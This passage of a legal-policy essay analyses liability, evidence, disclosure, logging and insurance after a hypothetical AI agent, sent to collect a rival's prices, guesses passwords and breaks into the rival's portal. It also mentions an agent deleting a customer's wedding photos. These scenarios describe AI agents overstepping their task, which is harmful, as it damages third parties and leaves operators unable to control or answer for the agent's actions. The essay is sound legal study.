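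The retailer's employee resembles the first user, so the arrow for the employee's instruction would probably be light. But the way the retailer set up its agent deserves a separate, heavier arrow. Mukherjee and Chang similarly draw one arrow for the company that designed tenant-screening software and another for the landlord who chose to use it, in a lawsuit alleging that the software disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The weight of the developer's arrow in the login case would depend on the developer's records. It would be heavy if tests had shown the model guessing passwords at locked pages and the developer had released it anyway.

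The method largely does not cover the volunteer, because Mukherjee and Chang consider it unnecessary for a simple script that does what its user commands. The court would have to judge the volunteer under ordinary negligence rules and then combine the result with the other shares. The method is also not strict liability, because a careful developer that could not have foreseen the harm and had built reasonable safeguards would not be at fault.

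There need to be limits on what counts as evidence of foresight. Mukherjee and Chang would count both the warnings a system produces and the knowledge contained in its training data. A model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of nearly every kind of crime, so counting its training data could also make almost every harm foreseeable. A logged warning about the step that caused the harm is much better evidence. Mukherjee and Chang leave the exact limits to the courts.

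The court also has to convert the ratings into amounts of money. Suppose it rates the retailer and the developer heavy and the volunteer light. If heavy counts as three and light as one, the volunteer owes a seventh of the loss, or about 129,000 euros. If heavy counts as five, the volunteer owes an eleventh, or about 82,000 euros. Mukherjee and Chang allow a court to use words or numbers and do not prescribe a scale, so the choice of scale could change the volunteer's share by about 47,000 euros on the same evidence.

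## Whether the facts can be proved and the damages collected

A court can divide the 900,000 euros only if it knows what happened. The rival can use its own server logs to trace the attempts to the retailer, but the logs do not record what the employee typed, whether the model or a person chose the portal, or whether anyone approved the attempts. Other parties hold most of that evidence.

| Evidence | Who has it | What it helps to decide | How it can disappear |
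|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's request and the agent's standing instructions | The retailer, and the developer if it ran the model | Whether the retailer asked for a break-in or risked one | The retailer deletes old conversations, or the employee used a private account |
| The login tester's version and description | The retailer's copy and the public repository | What limits and warnings the volunteer included | The retailer updates its copy, or the volunteer deletes the project |
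| The model's exact version | The developer, and the retailer if its software recorded it | Whether the developer already knew of the problem | The log has only a general name, which the developer later assigns to a newer model |
| Each tool call and its result | The retailer | At which step the break-in began | Logging was off |
| Approvals | The retailer | Whether a person saw the password attempts | The software recorded a click but not what was on the screen |
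| Safety tests | The developer | Whether the developer could have foreseen the break-in | The developer never ran the test or kept the result |

No general rule sets how long a business must keep these records, so how long they last depends mostly on software settings and contracts. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but the price search is probably not high-risk. Because lawsuits can start much later than that, the rival should write to the retailer at once and demand that it preserve everything. Many courts penalise a party that destroys evidence after such a warning.

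An expert could also rerun the agent to see whether it breaks in again. That requires the same model, the same version of the tester and the same instructions, and the developer may have retired the model by then. A single rerun would prove little, since a model can act differently on each run.

Government lawsuits may uncover evidence that a private claimant could not afford to obtain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over incidents including the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. If the case reaches disclosure, OpenAI's test records could show what a leading developer knew about such behaviour and when.

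### Disclosure and presumptions

The retailer and the developer have little reason to volunteer records that would hurt them. Articles 9 and 10 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive address this problem. The private customer whose wedding photos the agent deleted can use these articles, but the rival cannot because it is a company.

She must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can also take steps to keep trade secrets confidential, and it can require the developer to present the evidence in a form she can understand, which would help if the evidence is a huge file of test results. The developer can ask for evidence from her too.

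Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on her but lightens it. If the developer fails to disclose what it should, the court presumes the model was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused it. An agent that deletes photos while looking for prices has surely malfunctioned, though it may not be obvious whether the fault lies in the model or in the retailer's setup. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

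If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the court also presumes a defect, or its link with the damage, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that nobody yet knows whether national courts will apply the first presumption to technical breaches of the duty to disclose or only when key information is missing. The duty also covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that never logged its agent's actions has nothing to withhold. The claimant would then have to rely on the presumption for hard cases, and a company with careful records might be easier to sue than one with none. Courts could remove the advantage of having no records by presuming that any records the company could easily have kept would have counted against it.

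The rival depends on national procedure instead, which varies a lot. American and English courts order fairly broad disclosure, while German courts order much less.

Americans for Responsible Innovation propose a similar presumption for American law. If a claimant showed that the harm resulted from an agent departing from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the developer would be presumed liable. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it had complied or, where no standard exists, that it had maintained reasonable safeguards. The presumption would help the rival only if somebody had published a relevant practice, such as asking before trying passwords on an unlisted site. The group itself identifies the lack of settled standards as a major barrier to claims.

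Weak evidence hurts claimants most under the view that suppliers should answer only for what they knew or intended, because the rival would need the developer's internal messages, complaints and test results to show what the developer knew. Strict liability for operators needs the least evidence, since the rival can identify the retailer from its own logs. Holding everyone responsible falls in between, because the rival must still show that the company it sues was at fault or sold something defective, but the companies can argue about their shares after the rival has been paid.

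### Agents from several suppliers

In the login case, one agent did everything. Suppose instead that the retailer's agent passed the price search to a second company's research agent, which passed the login to a third company's agent. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, points out that no human may have chosen that combination, and the retailer may not know which agents took part. A court would need to know what instructions each agent gave the next, because "find the prices" could have become "get into the portal" at either step.

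Srinivasan describes such exchanges as "typically opaque, unlogged, and difficult to reconstruct after the fact". Existing doctrines assume a more orderly process. The component parts rule, for example, assumes that somebody selected the components in advance. California's AB 316 stops all three companies from blaming the AI's autonomy but does not determine which of them should pay.

Srinivasan would therefore require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. A common identity standard would connect each agent to its developer. Legislators would also choose a rule for dividing liability, such as joint and several liability, proportional shares or a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible. That presumption would help a victim who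 can identify only the coordinating agent. It would also give that agent's developer a reason to work only with suppliers that keep good logs, since the developer would need those logs to rebut it.

Much of the technology exists. The OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording agents' actions and tool calls, and the US standards agency NIST has made agent identity a research priority. But Srinivasan's rule covers handoffs between agents, and the volunteer's login tester is a tool, not an agent. The rule should cover tool calls as well, because if lawmakers adopted it as written, the companies could comply without recording the calls that tried the passwords.

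Logging creates security and privacy risks. A full record of the break-in would contain a working password and the rival's confidential prices, and a health insurer's agent would produce records full of medical details. Keeping these records for years would attract thieves and conflict with data protection rules that limit how long businesses may store personal data. Storage is cheap, but removing secrets and controlling access take skilled work, which burdens a small tool company more than a model developer.

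A narrower rule would reduce these problems. Each company could keep the contents of its own logs for, say, a year, and longer only after a complaint. It would give the other companies only a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the entry. A court could later check that the logs were genuine, and the companies would not have had to share their customers' data. But many claimants have more than a year to sue. The customer who lost her wedding photos, for instance, would have three years from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable.

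### Tying each agent to a legal person

A log that identifies an agent is of limited use if nobody knows who is legally responsible for the agent. Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority. They propose a registry that ties every AI system to at least one identified legal person. Software would check the agent's actions against legal rules while the agent worked, and revoking the agent's authority would serve as a "legal kill switch".

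The registry would add little in the basic login case, because the rival can already trace the attempts to the retailer. It would be more useful if the operator had rented servers under a false name, or if an employee had used an agent without the employer's knowledge. Blycha and colleagues believe that such unapproved use happens inside most organisations, though they offer no measurements of it.

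But the operators who most need identifying are the least likely to register. Websites could refuse unregistered agents only if they could recognise them, and the attempts to log in to the rival's portal looked ordinary. Registration would not settle how to divide the loss or ensure that the registered person could pay. It would also reduce privacy, since people have good reasons to send an agent to read about an illness or a political group without giving their names. The registry could partly address this by releasing names only under a court order. Blycha and colleagues themselves list control of the registry and participants outside the system among the unsolved problems.

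### What contracts can move

Businesses use contracts to shift a loss once they know who caused it. An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's loss. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year, and a disclaimer denies responsibility altogether.

Open-source licences rely on disclaimers. The MIT License, one of the most common, supplies software "as is", without any warranty, and excludes the authors' liability for claims arising from its use. The Apache License 2.0 has a similar exclusion, except where the law requires liability, for example for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. It also lets a business that redistributes the software sell its own warranty, provided it protects the original contributors from any resulting claims. If a company repackaged the login tester under that licence and guaranteed it as safe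 for agents, the volunteer could require the company to cover claims based on that guarantee.

Model developers' contracts are more varied. Several developers indemnify business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, but that does not help after a break-in. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO prospectus disclosed indemnities with no cap.

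Suppose the volunteer is out of the case, and a court sets the retailer's share at 600,000 euros and the developer's at 300,000. The retailer pays the rival the full 900,000 and asks the developer for 300,000. But the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, or 40,000 euros. If the cap applies to contribution claims, the retailer bears 860,000 euros and the developer 40,000. If the rival instead collects the full amount from the developer, and the retailer also promised to indemnify the developer for any use that breaks the developer's usage policy, the developer could recover all 900,000 from the retailer.

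These terms do not defeat the rival's claim, because the rival never agreed to them. Article 15 of the Directive likewise protects private victims from such terms. The terms can still weaken the developer's incentive to prevent a loss, since it has less reason to do so if it expects to pay 40,000 euros towards the loss rather than 300,000. The indemnity also covers only what the retailer can afford to pay.

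### Insurers' retreat

Insurance could pay the rival when the retailer can't. For years, most business policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI, which is known as "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this to the "silent cyber" cover of twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. Insurers responded with exclusions and separate cyber policies, and they are now doing the same with AI.

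In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes it for injury and damage from products and completed work.

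The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big I, quotes a definition that includes any machine-learning model trained on data that can create "content or responses". The login tester doesn't fit that definition, but if a company sold it and an AI agent used it to injure somebody, the company's insurer might still argue that the injury arose out of the model that called the tester. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports a similar concern that definitions do not distinguish a business's own AI from services it buys.

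These three forms matter less to the rival than they seem to, because general liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage and probably would not have paid for lost business anyway. The retailer would instead claim on its cyber policy or on errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, thinks such policies may still cover several kinds of AI loss. In 2025, however, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors-and-omissions and other policies, which removes cover for any use or development of AI. A retailer whose policy had that exclusion would probably have to pay the rival itself.

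In July 2026, Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers had adopted the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption in most types of policy but thought some insurers would charge more for the risk instead. According to the insurance analysts in Big I's later article, regulators had approved over 41% of the filings and rejected less than 1%. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for government measures to help build a market for AI insurance.

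Insurers have reasons for caution beyond the lack of past claims. A single flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of losses at once, so spreading risk over many customers may not work. In a survey by the Geneva Association (2025), a research body for the insurance industry, over 90% of businesses were interested in cover for generative AI, and two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. But the keenest tended to be heavy users of AI and firms that had already had serious incidents. If mainly those firms buy cover, premiums have to rise, and safer firms may drop out.

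A few specialist firms sell insurance specifically for AI. Armilla AI, an agency that issues policies on behalf of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market in London, says it launched the first such liability policy in April 2025. In January 2026, it raised its limit to 25 million dollars per organisation and extended its cover for autonomous agents (Armilla AI, 2026). That limit would easily cover one loss like the rival's, but about two dozen such losses in a year would use it up.

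The policy is less certain to cover a break-in. Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* describes a product that combines two policies. A cyber policy with a 10 million dollar limit covers breaches, and a separate AI policy covers an agent's actions where "no cyber event has occurred". The retailer's loss came from an agent's action that was also a breach, though of someone else's system. The product has rules for allocating losses between the two policies, which should help a customer that buys both. If a retailer bought cyber and AI policies from unrelated insurers, each insurer might say the other should pay.

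Insurance may not cover the largest losses. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company warned in a filing that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Sellers adds that insurance did not fully pay for the company's 1.5-billion-dollar copyright settlement. These limits weaken any plan that relies on developers' insurance after a catastrophe, but not the case for suing a leading developer over ordinary losses, since it could pay the rival's 900,000 euros out of its own funds.

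### Defendants out of reach

If the retailer is bankrupt and uninsured, the rival can recover in full only under the views that make the developer liable for the whole loss, alone or jointly with the others. If the retailer is bankrupt but insured, the rival may be able to claim from the insurer. English law, for example, lets a victim claim directly from an insolvent company's liability insurer, but the insurer can rely on the policy's exclusions. If the retailer accepted an AI exclusion to save on premiums, the rival could therefore go unpaid despite having had no say in it.

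The opposite is true if the developer is foreign. The rival might win a judgment at home that the courts in the developer's country do not recognise. The rival is better off suing the retailer, which can pursue the developer itself if the contract allows. A rule that made only developers liable would be the worst one for this victim, unless it made the operator take the developer's place, as the AI LEAD Act would.

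If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the customer who lost her photos could instead sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative under the Directive. If there is neither, she could sue the fulfilment service provider, a business that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch. If she can't identify any responsible business in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

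The list fits physical goods better than language models. Nobody warehouses or packages a model that customers reach over the internet, and if a retailer subscribes directly to a foreign developer, the claimant may have no importer or distributor to sue. She could more easily sue a European cloud company that resells the model, or the retailer itself if it built its own agent.

Being unable to identify the tool author usually hurts a victim less than losing either of the other defendants. A court may order the website that hosts the code to hand over any email address it has for the author, but a volunteer is unlikely to have 300,000 euros. The author's absence matters more if each party owes only its own share, because the retailer and the developer can then try to reduce their shares by blaming the author. A court can limit this by requiring them to prove what was wrong with the login tester,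 just as the rival would have to.

When nobody can pay, or nobody was at fault, a compensation fund is the remaining option. The Directive allows EU countries to use such funds, preferably without public money, where the liable businesses are insolvent or nobody is liable under its rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation call this the "net", because it compensates victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. A levy on developers and operators could pay for it, but would need to charge riskier businesses more to preserve their incentive to reduce risk. Like the rest of the Directive, the EU version would not help the rival.
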